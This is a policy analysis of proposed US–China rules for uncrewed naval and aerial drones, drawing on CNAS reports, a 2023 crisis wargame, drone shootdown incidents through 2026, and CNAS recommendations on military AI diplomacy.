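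New definitions of "warship" and "aircraft" would still leave out some craft. The US Navy has hired a company, Saildrone, to operate uncrewed boats for it in the Persian Gulf, and such boats may not belong to any navy. Baker (2025), in a paper for the Center for Global Security Research, expects small dual-use craft to suit the "gray zone", meaning pressure on a rival that stops short of war. Baker hypothesizes that friction between these craft and maritime law may contribute to unpredictable escalation. A government could get around an agreement between navies by using a contractor's boat to harass a rival's ships, much as China already uses civilian vessels. An agreement could close part of this gap by covering every craft that works for a military, whoever owns it, although the other side might struggle to prove who had hired it.

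### Civilian rules and the 2026 code for autonomous ships

All these agreements refer to civilian safety rules, so gaps in the civilian rules carry over to the military ones. The collision regulations require every vessel to keep a proper lookout by sight and hearing at all times. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, an article on Shugart's findings, treats this as impossible for an uncrewed vessel by definition. That is probably too strong. The rule doesn't specify where the lookout must be, so a person ashore who watches a boat's cameras and listens through its microphones is arguably keeping one. This is harder to argue for software with no person watching, and a remote operator can't keep a lookout when the boat loses its link.

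Shugart lists other parts of the regulations that need attention: terminology, lights, shapes and sound signals, distress signals, the role of a ship's master, and the responsibility of remote operators. He adds that autonomous navigation may reduce human error, the most common cause of collisions at sea.

When Shugart wrote, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, planned voluntary guidance on autonomous ships for 2025 and mandatory rules for 2028. The voluntary code came in 2026 instead, and under a timetable the IMO set in 2025, a mandatory version would not take effect until 2032. The code is for civilian cargo ships, so navies don't have to follow it. A voluntary code also can't amend the collision regulations, which are a separate treaty.

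While drafting the civilian code, IMO delegates agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master, who need not always be aboard. A similar rule could still help with naval drones by giving each one a named officer to explain and answer for its conduct. This would restore some of the personal responsibility that made the US–Soviet reviews effective. It would also help the drones meet the definition of a warship, which requires an officer in command.

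### What the other side could check

Shugart wants new rules to cover only what both sides can verify, and his report gives examples. He thinks outsiders could check:

- whether some craft are armed, and with what, if inspection by eye can show it;
- the position, speed, altitude and number of the craft they can observe;
- how the craft behave in routine encounters;
- their markings and lights;
- what they broadcast, either as spoken warnings or as the automatic signals by which ships and aircraft identify themselves, which observers can compare with their own sensor data.

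Outsiders could not readily check:

- whether a craft is autonomous or remotely controlled;
- what it, or its remote operator, would do in an emergency, such as whether it would use lethal force against an attacker or anything that came too close;
- how its government would react if somebody damaged, seized or destroyed it;
- whether a state operates the craft itself or pays a company to do so;
- which state owns or controls it, since several countries may have bought the same model;
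- how many uncrewed craft are in an area altogether, because they are often small and sometimes hard to detect;
- whether it carries nuclear weapons.

Most of what people fear about autonomous weapons is in the second list. Rules that cover only the first list would regulate ordinary traffic but not how a craft behaves under attack. Shugart accepts this limit because he expects the rules to be most useful in normal times, when they may keep a crisis from starting.

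Negotiators could move some items from the second list towards the first by changing how a craft qualifies for protection. For example, ownership is hard to verify, but observers can easily see whether a boat displays a flag and a number. If the agreement protected only marked craft, each government would have a reason to mark its own, and would find it harder to deny owning one later. A state that wanted deniability could still send unmarked boats, but the other side could seize them without breaking the agreement.

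Some Chinese experts believe that the United States misused arms control verification to gain access to Soviet society, and China prefers multilateral verification to bilateral arrangements. This is one reason to take new rules to the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, as Shugart suggests. Other navies could then adopt them too, and China would not be submitting to American scrutiny alone. The two countries have drawn on a multilateral text before, since the 2014 memorandum cites the symposium's code as a guide to behaviour.

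### Three ways to extend the rules

Shugart offers three options and recommends pursuing them in order, if political conditions allow. The United States would first declare that its own uncrewed vessels and aircraft will follow the 2014 and 2015 memorandums and the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, whatever China does. Allies and partners that have accepted the code could declare that their uncrewed craft will follow it too. He names Australia, Canada, France, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea as candidates.

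He told Breaking Defense that the United States would concede little, because it would probably program its craft to behave this way anyway. A declaration would also put pressure on Beijing and let Washington shape the debate. Drawing on research on norms, the report adds that whoever describes a problem first tends to set how others see it. Early adopters can then present their rule as best practice and those who refuse it as rogues. Predictable American craft would also reduce the risk of accidents even if Chinese craft were unpredictable, just as careful drivers have fewer crashes than reckless ones on the same roads.

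The first of these arguments also implies a limit on what a declaration can achieve. If American craft would behave this way anyway, announcing it changes only what Chinese officers expect. That is still useful if the officers believe the announcement and have been told what to look for. The comparison with careful drivers applies to accidents but not to harassment, because careful driving doesn't deter another driver who wants to cause a collision.

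Shugart concedes that a declaration might make China more suspicious because the United States would be writing the rules first. *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, by the Chinese think tank SCSPI, already objects to a US handbook on naval law that treats maritime drones as warships with sovereign immunity, meaning that no other state may board or seize them. It calls this the "most egregious example" of Washington trying to make international law by itself. A declaration could avoid part of this dispute if the United States promised only that its drones would behave as warships should, without claiming warships' legal privileges for them. But the declaration would then not protect the drones from boarding and seizure, which is one of the gaps Shugart wants to close.

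His second option is for American and Chinese negotiators to amend the existing agreements slightly so that they explicitly cover uncrewed craft. Both governments would also state that they will follow current international guidance as far as practicable until the civilian bodies revise it. The Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2015) already allows the two sides to modify the annexes or add new ones by mutual consent, and they added the air rules this way only ten months after signing the original. The delay at the IMO makes this option less attractive than it looked in 2024, because the wait for revised civilian rules could now last into the 2030s.

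Shugart sees several reasons for China to agree. Chinese military doctrine stresses "effective control" of a crisis, which includes avoiding accidental war. China's growing nuclear arsenal may also give both countries more interest in stability. Zhou's point that China wants American forces to stay away is a reason to doubt that China would agree. Neither the Chinese statement on the November 2026 session nor the American one on the May session mentions uncrewed craft. Both are short, so the officers may have raised the subject in private, but nothing public suggests that an amendment is under negotiation.

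The third option is a wider agreement with new obligations. Shugart's plans cover roughly five to fifteen years. Amendments would come early, and a comprehensive set of rules could follow by 2039, once both militaries had more experience with uncrewed craft.

### The main provisions of a wider agreement

A list CNAS (2024) published with the report includes radio frequencies on which crewed ships and aircraft could reach uncrewed ones, where feasible. Uncrewed aircraft would have to fly in ways that minimise the hazard to others. Each side would also avoid blinding the other's navigation and collision-avoidance sensors or disrupting its control and communication systems.

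The ban on interference fills the clearest gap in the 2014 memorandum, but it could lead captains to shoot down drones they would otherwise have jammed. Jamming the control link is one of the gentler ways to stop an unidentified drone that is flying towards a warship. A captain forbidden to jam it must either let it approach or shoot it down. An exception for craft that come within an agreed distance of a crewed ship would permit jamming in such cases, and would give drone owners a reason to keep their craft further away.

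Shugart's signal for a craft that is no longer under effective control has a civilian precedent. Under the collision regulations, a ship that cannot manoeuvre shows two red lights at night or two black balls by day, so that others know to keep clear. But such a ship usually drifts, while a drone with faulty software may continue at full speed. The drone also has to detect the fault before it can signal. It can easily detect the loss of its radio link, but it usually cannot detect that its software has misinterpreted its surroundings. In that case the owner would have to give the warning, over the radio or a hotline, and might be reluctant to admit the fault.

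Either side could suspend the measures, except those on nuclear weapons, at any time and for as long as it needed. Shugart proposes the same right for the declaration and the minimal amendment. He expects states to set such rules aside in a serious crisis anyway, partly because they may want to use drones as a less dangerous way to pressure each other, an idea CNAS examined in a crisis exercise. A right to suspend probably makes states more likely to sign, and suspending the rules openly damages trust less than cheating. But it is much looser than the 1972 agreement, which required six months' notice to leave. It also undermines the temporary unarmed zones that Shugart wants the militaries to announce in a crisis, because either side could suspend the rules for those zones during that crisis.

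A suspension could cause alarm. If Washington announced one during a confrontation, Chinese commanders would have to consider whether American drones were about to attack. A delay of perhaps 48 hours before any suspension took effect would make it less useful as cover for a surprise attack and give diplomats time to ask what it meant.

The promise to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed ships, aircraft and undersea vessels is the only measure that neither side could suspend, yet Shugart lists it among the things outsiders cannot readily verify. Barring suspension of a promise that is hard to verify is defensible if both governments already want to keep people aboard anything that carries a nuclear weapon, since neither would then have much reason to cheat. The promise would also need a careful definition of an uncrewed aircraft. Shugart's study includes loitering munitions, which circle an area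 before striking, because some can now return to base and the line between them and other drones is blurring. A loose definition might accidentally ban nuclear cruise missiles. One expert told Shugart that the promise might also conflict with Pentagon policy, under which officials do not discuss whether particular ships, submarines or aircraft have nuclear weapons aboard. The promise would disclose that uncrewed craft carry none, but not which crewed craft do.

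## The CNAS crisis exercise and the record of drone losses

Before Shugart published his proposals, he had a group of experts play through a crisis in which some of the proposed rules were already in force. The main conclusions were that the United States would gain from following the rules even if China refused them or cheated, but that either country might drop them in a serious crisis because destroying a drone is a fairly safe way to push back. The second conclusion depends on how governments react to losing a drone, and real losses since 2016 provide some evidence of how they do.

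### A 2030 crisis in the Spratly Islands

The exercise was the last part of the workshop CNAS ran in Washington in early September 2023. Founders Pledge paid $100,000 towards the project from its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. On its advice, a fund run by the German donor organisation Effektiv Spenden gave another $100,000 for the workshop. The Pentagon had just announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous craft within two years.

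The guests included current and former senior officials from the Defense and State Departments, high-ranking officers, diplomats, academics and AI experts, some of them from leading AI companies. After an off-the-record dinner with a senior US official, they discussed a draft of Shugart's report. Some had recently taken part in a Track II dialogue with Chinese experts and described what they thought China would accept.

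Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, then ran the crisis exercise. In the scenario, set in 2030, China is holding live-fire drills in the Spratly Islands and harassing the Philippines. The United States sends a carrier strike group to support its ally. Both sides have filled the area with aerial drones, uncrewed boats and small uncrewed submarines. The participants split into groups and worked out how the crisis might unfold, depending on which confidence-building measures China and the United States had adopted beforehand.

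### What one exercise can show

An exercise like this is good at exposing flaws in a plan, and the Founders Pledge staff member who attended thought it had uncovered several in the draft. The participants concluded that states may abandon the measures in a crisis. This counts against Shugart's own proposals, so the hosts are unlikely to have steered their guests towards it. The case for adopting the rules alone deserves more caution, because the participants had just read a paper arguing for such rules.

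Comparing groups that had different rules is a weak experiment. If one group keeps the peace and another goes to war, the reason may be the rules or one forceful participant. Repeating the exercise with new people would help to separate the two, and so would changing the scenario. For example, CSIS's *Tabletop Exercise Takeaways* describes an exercise on technologies for tracking a crisis that used both an early confrontation with China and a more advanced one with North Korea. A conclusion that holds in two such different cases is less likely to depend on the details of one scenario.

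Founders Pledge mentions no Chinese officers or officials in its description of the participants. The exercise could therefore show what the invited experts expected of China, but not what Chinese commanders would do.

The exercise also can't test Shugart's expectation that his rules will help most in ordinary times, because it lasted one afternoon and its 2030 scenario began close to war. The evidence would have to come from years of routine encounters, like the record of the 1972 agreement.

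### Following the rules alone

The first conclusion, which Breaking Defense called counterintuitive, makes sense for some measures. A measure is worth adopting alone if it leaves the United States better off whether or not China reciprocates. Showing standard lights and publishing a radio frequency for reaching a drone's operators both pass this test, because Chinese captains who ignore the rules themselves can still use the information to avoid a collision.

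A promise not to jam or blind the other side's drones fails the test, because American captains would give up one of their milder defences while their own drones remained exposed to jamming. The conclusion is therefore convincing for measures that make American craft easier to understand, but much less so for measures that limit how American forces respond to Chinese craft.

Cheating is also worse than refusal in one respect. A captain who believes that China is following the rules may let an approaching drone come too close, while one who knows that China has rejected them will treat it with suspicion. The United States can avoid most of this risk by following the rules without relying on China to do the same.

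### The half-rung and the stability-instability paradox

Strategists often picture escalation as a ladder from diplomatic protests to nuclear war. CNAS calls uncrewed systems a potential "half-rung" on this ladder. Shooting down a drone is a stronger step than harassing one, but it kills nobody. The attacker can show that it is serious, and the victim can accept the loss without having to explain to the public why it is not retaliating for sailors' deaths.

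Shugart connects this with the stability-instability paradox, an idea from the Cold War. If two countries can destroy each other with nuclear weapons, neither wants a full-scale war, but each may feel safer starting a small fight because it expects the other to stop short of nuclear war. For example, India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. In Shugart's version, drones may cause more confrontations and even "bloodless violence", but make each confrontation easier to end.

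Whether this makes war less likely overall depends on how many clashes there are and how often one leads to war. As an invented example, suppose two countries have one clash a year between crewed aircraft, with a 2% chance of war. If drones replace the aircraft and the countries have ten clashes a year, each with a 0.1% chance of war, the yearly risk falls to about 1%. With thirty such clashes, it rises to about 3%. Shugart's argument gives a good reason to expect each clash to be less dangerous, but it doesn't show that this outweighs the increase in their number.

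There will probably be more chances for such clashes in the South China Sea. Zhang (2026), in *US shifts South China Sea reconnaissance towards drones, Philippines*, reported a think tank's finding that the United States was relying more on drones for surveillance there. Private companies are operating drones there too. According to The Straits Times' *Commercial sea drone captures footage of Chinese warship in Philippine waters* (2026), a small Californian manufacturer said one of its sea drones had sailed close enough to a Chinese warship to film it.

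Treating the loss of a drone as a half-rung on the escalation ladder also works only if both sides see it that way. A navy that loses one reconnaissance drone can wait before responding, but a fleet that loses most of its drones may no longer be able to detect an incoming missile attack, and its commander may assume the other side destroyed them to hide one. Because the first effective strike matters so much in missile warfare, the commander could then see the loss of the drones as the start of a war, even though nobody has died.

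### Wargames with and without a crew

Lin-Greenberg (2020), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested the claim about drone losses more rigorously than the CNAS exercise could. Teams of national security professionals decided how to respond after another country shot down an American military aircraft. Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned whether the aircraft was a drone or had a crew, and kept the scenarios otherwise identical.

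Military Times reported in *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) that all three teams that lost airmen approved strikes on the other country's forces, and two of them also sent troops into enemy territory to recover the wreckage and the crew's remains. None of the four teams that lost a drone launched strikes, though all four thought some response was necessary. If having a crew aboard had no effect on the decision to strike, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams that chose to strike were the same three that lost airmen.

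Seven teams is a small number, but Lin-Greenberg (2022) supported the result with a survey experiment. The experiment is the best evidence for the half-rung because random assignment makes it unlikely that anything other than the presence of a crew explains the difference. The evidence is mainly about Americans, however. The players whom Military Times quotes are US officers, and Chinese leaders might react differently to losing a drone over waters they claim. Each team also faced only one shootdown, and a government might react more strongly after repeated losses.

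Lin-Greenberg later wrote a book arguing that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder." In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg explains that governments are more willing to send drones into disputes and less likely to retaliate when drones are lost. Shugart's paradox combines these two tendencies, so the lower likelihood of retaliation is not by itself a reason to expect fewer wars.

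### The glider and the Global Hawk

On 15 December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater glider about 50 nautical miles off Subic Bay in the Philippines, while the American survey ship *Bowditch* was trying to recover it. A glider is a small, slow uncrewed craft that collects data such as the temperature and saltiness of the water. The United States protested, and China returned the glider five days later.

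The glider's seizure is weak evidence for the half-rung because the glider was cheap and unarmed, so Washington had little reason to use force anyway. The seizure better illustrates the gap in the 2014 memorandum, whose rule on consent before boarding or salvage appears not to cover uncrewed vessels. The Pentagon called the glider a sovereign immune vessel, a status that some Chinese experts still dispute for maritime drones.

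Iran's destruction of a US Navy Global Hawk on 20 June 2019 is a much harder test. The large surveillance drone cost more than $100 million, and relations were already tense because the United States had left the Iran nuclear deal the year before. The two governments disagreed over whether the drone had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian targets but called them off shortly before they were due to begin. He said a general had estimated that 150 people would die, which was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone."

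The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the incident did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. Trump's explanation supports this, though presidents don't always give their real reasons and he had other reasons to avoid a war. The case also shows how unreliable the half-rung can be, since Trump had initially approved an attack and the outcome depended on him changing his mind late.

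Iran seems to have deliberately shot down the drone as a step short of attacking a crewed aircraft. An Iranian commander said afterwards that an American P-8 patrol aircraft with 35 people aboard had been flying near the drone, and that Iran had chosen not to shoot it down. If that account is true, the drone gave Iran an option for using force that it would not otherwise have had. Iran may have used that option instead of a more dangerous attack, or it may not have attacked at all if the only target had been a crewed aircraft.

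### The Black Sea collision of 2023

On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then struck it. The drone crashed into the sea. The United States protested and released video of the encounter, but did not respond with force. Russia's defence minister nominated the pilots for state awards. American drones reportedly kept further south afterwards. If so, Russia gained something by harassing the drone, and other governments may conclude that harassing drones works.

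Shugart wrote in May 2024 that the fighter's conduct would have violated the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had been a crewed aircraft. The CNAS report, published about five weeks earlier, had judged that confidence-building measures probably would not have prevented the incident. These statements are compatible because extending the agreement to drones would have made the conduct a breach without removing Russia's reasons for it.

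The report's view is better supported. The 1972 agreement did not stop a Russian fighter from flying very close to a crewed American patrol aircraft over the same sea in 2017. A government that gives its pilots awards for harassing a drone is also unlikely to discipline them over a complaint at the annual review.

Wider coverage might still have helped a little. The harassment was clearly deliberate, but American officials were unsure whether the pilot meant to hit the drone. An agreed minimum distance could reduce collisions by pilots who want to intimidate an operator without destroying the aircraft. It would also have given American officials a clearer standard for judging the video. It would not have stopped a pilot with orders to bring the drone down.

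### The fighting with Iran in 2026

The 2026 confrontation between the United States and Iran included losses of both crewed and uncrewed aircraft within a few months. On 3 February, an American F-35C shot down an Iranian drone heading for the carrier *Abraham Lincoln* (Martinez 2026, *US fighter jet shoots down Iranian drone approaching US aircraft carrier*). TWZ's *F-35 From USS Abraham Lincoln Shoots Down Iranian Drone* quotes a US military spokesman as saying the drone had approached "with unclear intent." The carrier was about 500 miles from Iran's coast.

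The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, but the shootdown does not seem to have been the cause. *IRGC Claims Shot Down US MQ-9 Drone in Strait of Hormuz* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives Iran's alleged nuclear programme as the reason for the attack.

Iran shot down a US Army Apache helicopter in early June, during a ceasefire. The United States began strikes on Iran the next day, according to Scripps News' *US begins new 'self-defense strikes' against Iran* (2026). HNGN's *U.S. Begins 'Self-Defense' Strikes on Iran After Apache Downing, CENTCOM Says* (2026) reports that Trump had been saying a peace deal was days away. The loss of a crewed aircraft brought an armed response even though the president had a strong reason to hold back, as the half-rung argument predicts.

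Other events that month fit the argument less well. On 5 June, American forces shot down four Iranian drones heading towards the Strait of Hormuz and then struck Iranian radar sites, according to The New Indian Express' *US shoots down Iranian drones near Hormuz, launches retaliatory radar strikes* (2026). Later in June, they attacked Iranian targets again after a drone attack on a commercial ship, an episode that CBS News' *U.S. strikes targets in Iran after Iranian drone attack on cargo ship* (2026) describes as a challenge to the ceasefire.

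In these two cases the United States was responding to drones that had attacked a ship or that it regarded as a threat, not to the loss of a drone. The half-rung argument concerns how a government responds to losing a machine, so it gives no reason to expect restraint from a government that a machine has attacked. This makes the argument less useful in a crisis like the one in the CNAS exercise, where many of the drones would be armed and a captain would often have to guess an approaching drone's purpose.

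Iran's Revolutionary Guards also claimed to have shot down American MQ-9s, once in June, according to PressTV's *IRGC downs MQ-9 near Strait of Hormuz* (2026), and again in August. Even if true, the claims are weak evidence of how Washington reacts to losing a drone, because the June loss came during an exchange of attacks that was already under way.

Governments often accept the loss of crewed aircraft too. China did not use force after the 2001 collision near Hainan, which killed its pilot. So when a drone loss does not lead to fighting, that does not prove the loss of a crewed aircraft would have led to war. The Global Hawk and Apache cases, together with Lin-Greenberg's experiments, make it likely that Washington is slower to retaliate for a drone than for a crew, but the evidence that Beijing would be slower is much weaker.

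### Which rules to keep in a crisis

If shooting down drones can relieve tension in a crisis, a rule against interfering with them may do harm. The attacker would still have its reasons to shoot, and the victim would have to respond to a broken agreement as well as the loss of a drone. This is a reasonable argument for allowing states to suspend the rule.

A deliberate shootdown doesn't justify suspending rules on radio frequencies, standard lights and a signal for a craft that is out of control. A shootdown works as a limited message only if the other side can tell that it was deliberate and limited. If a software fault makes two drones collide, the collision could look like an attack, and the response might go further than either government wants. The rules reduce this confusion, though they can't stop a government that decides to shoot down a drone.

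The suspension clause in Shugart's proposal covers both the safety rules and the rules against interference. Negotiators could instead let states suspend only the rules against interference and keep the safety rules in force throughout a crisis. A state that wanted to use drones to apply pressure would lose little by agreeing, because it too would need the other side to understand what it was doing.

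## CNAS advice on negotiating military AI with China, 2023 to 2026

In a CNAS report of July 2023, Jacob Stokes and Alexander Sullivan, with Noah Greene, described five "pathways" by which military AI could expose the United States and China to strategic risks, which they define as a greater risk of armed conflict or the threat of nuclear war. They preferred this term to "strategic stability", which has many competing definitions, some covering only parts of the nuclear balance. They advised competing and negotiating with China over military AI at the same time. Stokes has since revised this advice several times, mostly with other co-authors, recommending somewhat different measures each time.

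### Five pathways to war

Stokes gave the reasoning behind the pathways in his February 2024 testimony, which he partly adapted from the report.

The first pathway is a gradual shift in the military balance. Chinese software could predict which aircraft engines are about to fail, so that mechanics replace them in time and more aircraft can fly. Other programs could plan supply deliveries and train pilots, and drones could accompany crewed fighters into combat. No single improvement would cause much alarm, but together they could give China a military edge, and its leaders might then think they could win a war over Taiwan. Stokes considers such a shift perhaps the most likely source of risk, though it would be hard to measure and AI would be only one of its causes.

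In the second pathway, AI could distort leaders' decisions. In a standoff, a program that summarises intelligence might mistake a Chinese exercise for preparations to attack. If events were moving at machine speed, the president's advisers might have an hour to check the summary instead of a day. Fake videos of a sinking American ship might also spread online and make waiting look weak. Stokes warns of bad information, less time and large-scale manipulation, and the three would be worst in combination.

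Stokes's third pathway is uncrewed autonomous systems, which add the risk of deliberate escalation to that of accidental and inadvertent escalation. A government that might never have risked a crewed fleet might send drones to surround a disputed outpost, either because none of its people would die there or because drones were better at the job. The defenders could still open fire. This is the pessimistic side of Shugart's half-rung argument.

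The fourth pathway is surveillance. AI can find patterns in far more data than human analysts could read, which gives states reason to put sensors in many more places, including some where they have few agreed rules. In Stokes's example, one country sends a surveillance balloon, the other treats it as an intrusion and shoots it down, and neither can point to an accepted rule. Much of this happened in February 2023, although that dispute was about where the balloon flew and had little to do with AI.

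The last pathway involves command, control and communications, the systems leaders use to direct their forces. Chinese strategists plan to attack the links that hold American forces together, such as satellites, data networks and supply systems, instead of fighting ship against ship. AI would help them find weak links and hit them quickly. An American commander might lose contact with several satellites during a crisis and not know whether the cause was a fault, a limited warning or the start of a war. A commander who expects to soon lose the remaining links has a reason to fire missiles while orders can still reach them. Stokes calls this "use or lose" pressure and expects it to affect both countries.

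The testimony also describes a nuclear risk. AI might one day combine data from many sensors to track mobile missile launchers and even submarines. A state that can no longer hide its nuclear weapons may fear losing them in a first strike, so it may build more or plan to launch them sooner. In 2024 Stokes called such tracking theoretical but possibly feasible in the medium term. Chinese experts already worry that the United States will acquire this ability, and Stokes thinks their concern may be one reason China is expanding its arsenal.

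All of this is reasoning about what could happen, and there is little evidence yet about what has happened. Stokes cites researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who analysed 343 Chinese military equipment contracts and found seven areas of AI investment, from autonomous vehicles to target recognition. But a contract doesn't show that a system works or that any unit has it. Stokes told the commission that none of China's lethal weapons then appeared to have meaningful AI-based autonomy. In a press release for the report, CNAS (2023) quoted its prediction that most changes in the near and medium term would be "incremental and narrow." AI has since advanced faster than that prediction implied, but how far the Chinese military has caught up is much less clear. In a May 2026 CNAS article, Stokes and Daniel Remler still described its ambitions as "clear but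 untested."

### The nine recommendations of 2023

Two of the recommendations are openly competitive. Washington should take "bold action" to constrain China's progress in AI for military use and repression, but narrowly enough to avoid harming itself, and it should keep its own military AI at the cutting edge. Another recommendation is to collect more intelligence on Chinese military AI. Stokes later suggested that this intelligence also cover data China might obtain from Russia's weapons in Ukraine and Syria.

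Stokes also recommends two steps on norms. The United States should develop and follow good practices for military AI, and it should promote them among allies and in international bodies. Stokes considers this urgent because military AI has no inherited rules, so states are writing them now.

The remaining four deal more directly with the risk of war with China. The most specific is to negotiate risk reduction and confidence-building measures on military AI. A CNAS commentary in the South China Morning Post (2023) had asked for the same in March, arguing that the two countries had to go beyond unilateral statements. In his testimony, Stokes suggested three topics with which to begin:

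- Officials could work towards a ranking of military uses of AI by how dangerous they are.
- The two militaries could exchange selected information about how they test AI systems.
- The governments could discuss how to put into practice the principle that humans stay involved in any action related to nuclear weapons.

The ranking is difficult. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao repeats the American scholar Melanie Sisson's warning that nobody has an accepted way to estimate how likely any type of AI-powered military crisis is. Negotiators could put nuclear launch at the top and spare-parts software near the bottom without exact probabilities, but they would probably disagree about everything in between. American officials might worry most about Chinese drones near Taiwan, and Chinese officials about American software that searches for missile launchers. The disagreement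 could be useful because each side would learn what the other fears.

Stokes and Sullivan also want Washington to keep pursuing general crisis mechanisms, such as hotlines, that would apply whether or not AI had caused an incident. In the first hours, nobody may know whether AI was at fault, and a channel reserved for AI incidents might go unused while officials found out. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* draws a similar distinction between governance, which makes AI-powered crises less likely, and preparedness, which limits the damage when one occurs and would include general mechanisms. China, however, has refused to use such mechanisms at tense moments, as in the balloon crisis.

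Another recommendation is to make military AI a fundamental part of diplomacy on nuclear weapons and strategic stability. This would focus talks on the area where an AI error could do the most harm, but it would also tie progress on AI to a subject that China has long avoided. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years* treats the November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons as a small sign that anxiety about AI had weakened this reluctance. If so, AI could help open nuclear talks. But one short statement is weak evidence, and a government can promise to keep humans in control without revealing anything about its arsenal.

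The last of the four is to reduce dangers that AI did not create but could make worse through its speed and unpredictability. For instance, missiles that a military must fire early or lose are dangerous in any crisis, and more so when leaders have less time to think. This is sensible, but it is the broadest item on the list, since it could cover most of the military relationship between the two countries.

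In testimony six months later, Stokes made five recommendations instead of the earlier nine. The competitive ones and the call for better intelligence were almost unchanged. The four on reducing risk became a single call to engage China "in a clear-eyed way" on military AI, with modest expectations, and general crisis mechanisms no longer had their own recommendation. The testimony was more precise about what to discuss first, and it kept the nuclear link as one of the three early topics and as part of the advice on norms.

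### Competing and negotiating at the same time

Stokes and Sullivan in effect advised Washington to slow China's military AI, speed up its own and ask Beijing to accept shared restraints. Wang's newspaper summary, *China's military AI advances likely to raise risk of US conflict*, presented the advice to slow China alongside the call for shared restraints, and a Chinese reader might well have wondered how the two were compatible.

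Export controls and incident agreements are compatible because they deal with different dangers. No treaty will stop China from gaining an edge through better aircraft maintenance, because no government would agree to limit how well it maintains its aircraft. If that edge is a threat, Washington has to match it or slow China's progress. But export controls don't give Washington a way to explain to a Chinese admiral why an American drone boat has just rammed a frigate. The Cold War offers a precedent for doing both, since the American and Soviet navies kept building ships and spying on each other after the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement.

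Stokes calls dialogue with China important but "just one pillar" of a wider strategy. Stokes and Remler add that talks can strengthen deterrence, because American officials can use them to tell China how the United States would respond to particular acts. Some former officials agree with the general approach, including Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) argues that neither country can safely race ahead without engaging the other on AI's dangers, though he is partly defending a policy he helped to run.

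The case against begins with the security dilemma, in which a state's efforts to protect itself make its rival feel less safe, and the rival responds in kind. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that confidence-building measures on AI require the two countries to get past this dilemma, and that cooperation has become harder as the world's technology has split into separate systems. The first pathway illustrates the problem, because if a Chinese edge would raise the risk of war, Chinese leaders may believe an American edge would too. Stokes and Sullivan wrote for American and allied policymakers and did not examine the American approach in depth, so they give this possibility less attention than it deserves.

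They propose keeping the constraints narrow, but this is difficult with a general-purpose technology because the same chips can train military and medical models. In his testimony, Stokes approved of Washington's "aggressive" chip controls, its limits on investment and its sanctions on firms tied to the Chinese military, and said officials would have to keep updating these measures as China found ways around them. Chinese officials may not see the measures as narrow if they expand to close each loophole, whatever their purpose.

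If Washington follows the recommendation on intelligence and tries to find out how good Chinese military AI is, Chinese officers will have an obvious reason to suspect that a proposal to exchange information about testing is a trap. The United States could reduce this suspicion by disclosing its own testing procedures first.

It is also unclear what the United States would offer in return. Chinese officials would presumably like relief from chip controls, but Stokes does not propose easing those controls in exchange for restraint. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, would come closer to negotiating actual limits. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, he wants safety agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain American capabilities too. The article objects that this treats a dialogue about risk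 as an arms control negotiation. Without a trade, the talks have to rest on an interest both sides already have.

There is some evidence of a shared interest. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict* describes Sam Bresnick's review of more than 50 Chinese academic articles, which found that many defence experts worried that AI could cause rapid and uncontrollable escalation. But these experts would not be giving the orders in a crisis, and the same article describes Beijing as reluctant to manage crises with the United States. Stokes also sees conflicting motives among Chinese leaders. The Communist Party insists on political control of the military and might distrust software whose decisions nobody can explain. But it might also trust a machine it has programmed more than an officer whose loyalty it doubts.

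The historical record gives only limited support to the claim that constraints make Beijing refuse to talk. CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* disclosed in May 2022 that the Chinese military had refused to discuss the risks of military AI with the Pentagon. Washington imposed its sweeping controls on advanced chips five months later, so they can't have caused the refusal, although the United States had already restricted sales to some Chinese firms. China suspended military contacts in 2008, 2010 and 2022 because of disputes over Taiwan. The human-control statement of 2024 came while the chip controls were in force, and the two militaries held maritime talks during the tariff war of 2025.

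This doesn't show that the controls are harmless. The 2024 statement required little of either government and revealed nothing about their systems, so it was the kind of measure most likely to survive a technology war. According to Brookings, even that statement took long and halting dialogue, much of it among people outside government, when there was no official engagement. Exchanging information about tests would require far more trust. The advice to compete and negotiate is therefore workable for pledges, hotlines and rules of the road, but much less convincing for anything that requires either military to reveal its weaknesses.

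### Nuclear weapons and Russia in the 2025 report

In February 2025 Stokes published a sequel, *Averting AI Armageddon*, with Colin Kahl of Stanford University and two CNAS colleagues, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Nicholas Lokker. The paper narrowed the subject to AI and nuclear weapons but widened the proposed diplomacy to include Russia. They argued that China's growing arsenal had turned a nuclear order led by two countries into a less stable one led by three.

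Kahl, Stokes and their colleagues think the danger of any particular use of AI depends on three things: what role humans keep, whether the AI system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. A warning program would be a single point of failure if no separate radar or satellite could check its alarms. AI would help attackers more if it found submarines faster than their crews learned to hide them. These tests are more useful than a general demand for human control because two systems can both leave the final decision to a person and not be equally dangerous. For example, an officer with only one source of information may supervise a machine but be unable to correct its mistakes.

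Three of the report's eight recommendations concern diplomacy or norms:

- American officials should bring AI into talks about nuclear and other strategic risks, and bring those risks into talks about AI. The 2023 report had asked only for the first.
- They should promote norms for the safe use of AI around nuclear arsenals and other strategic capabilities.
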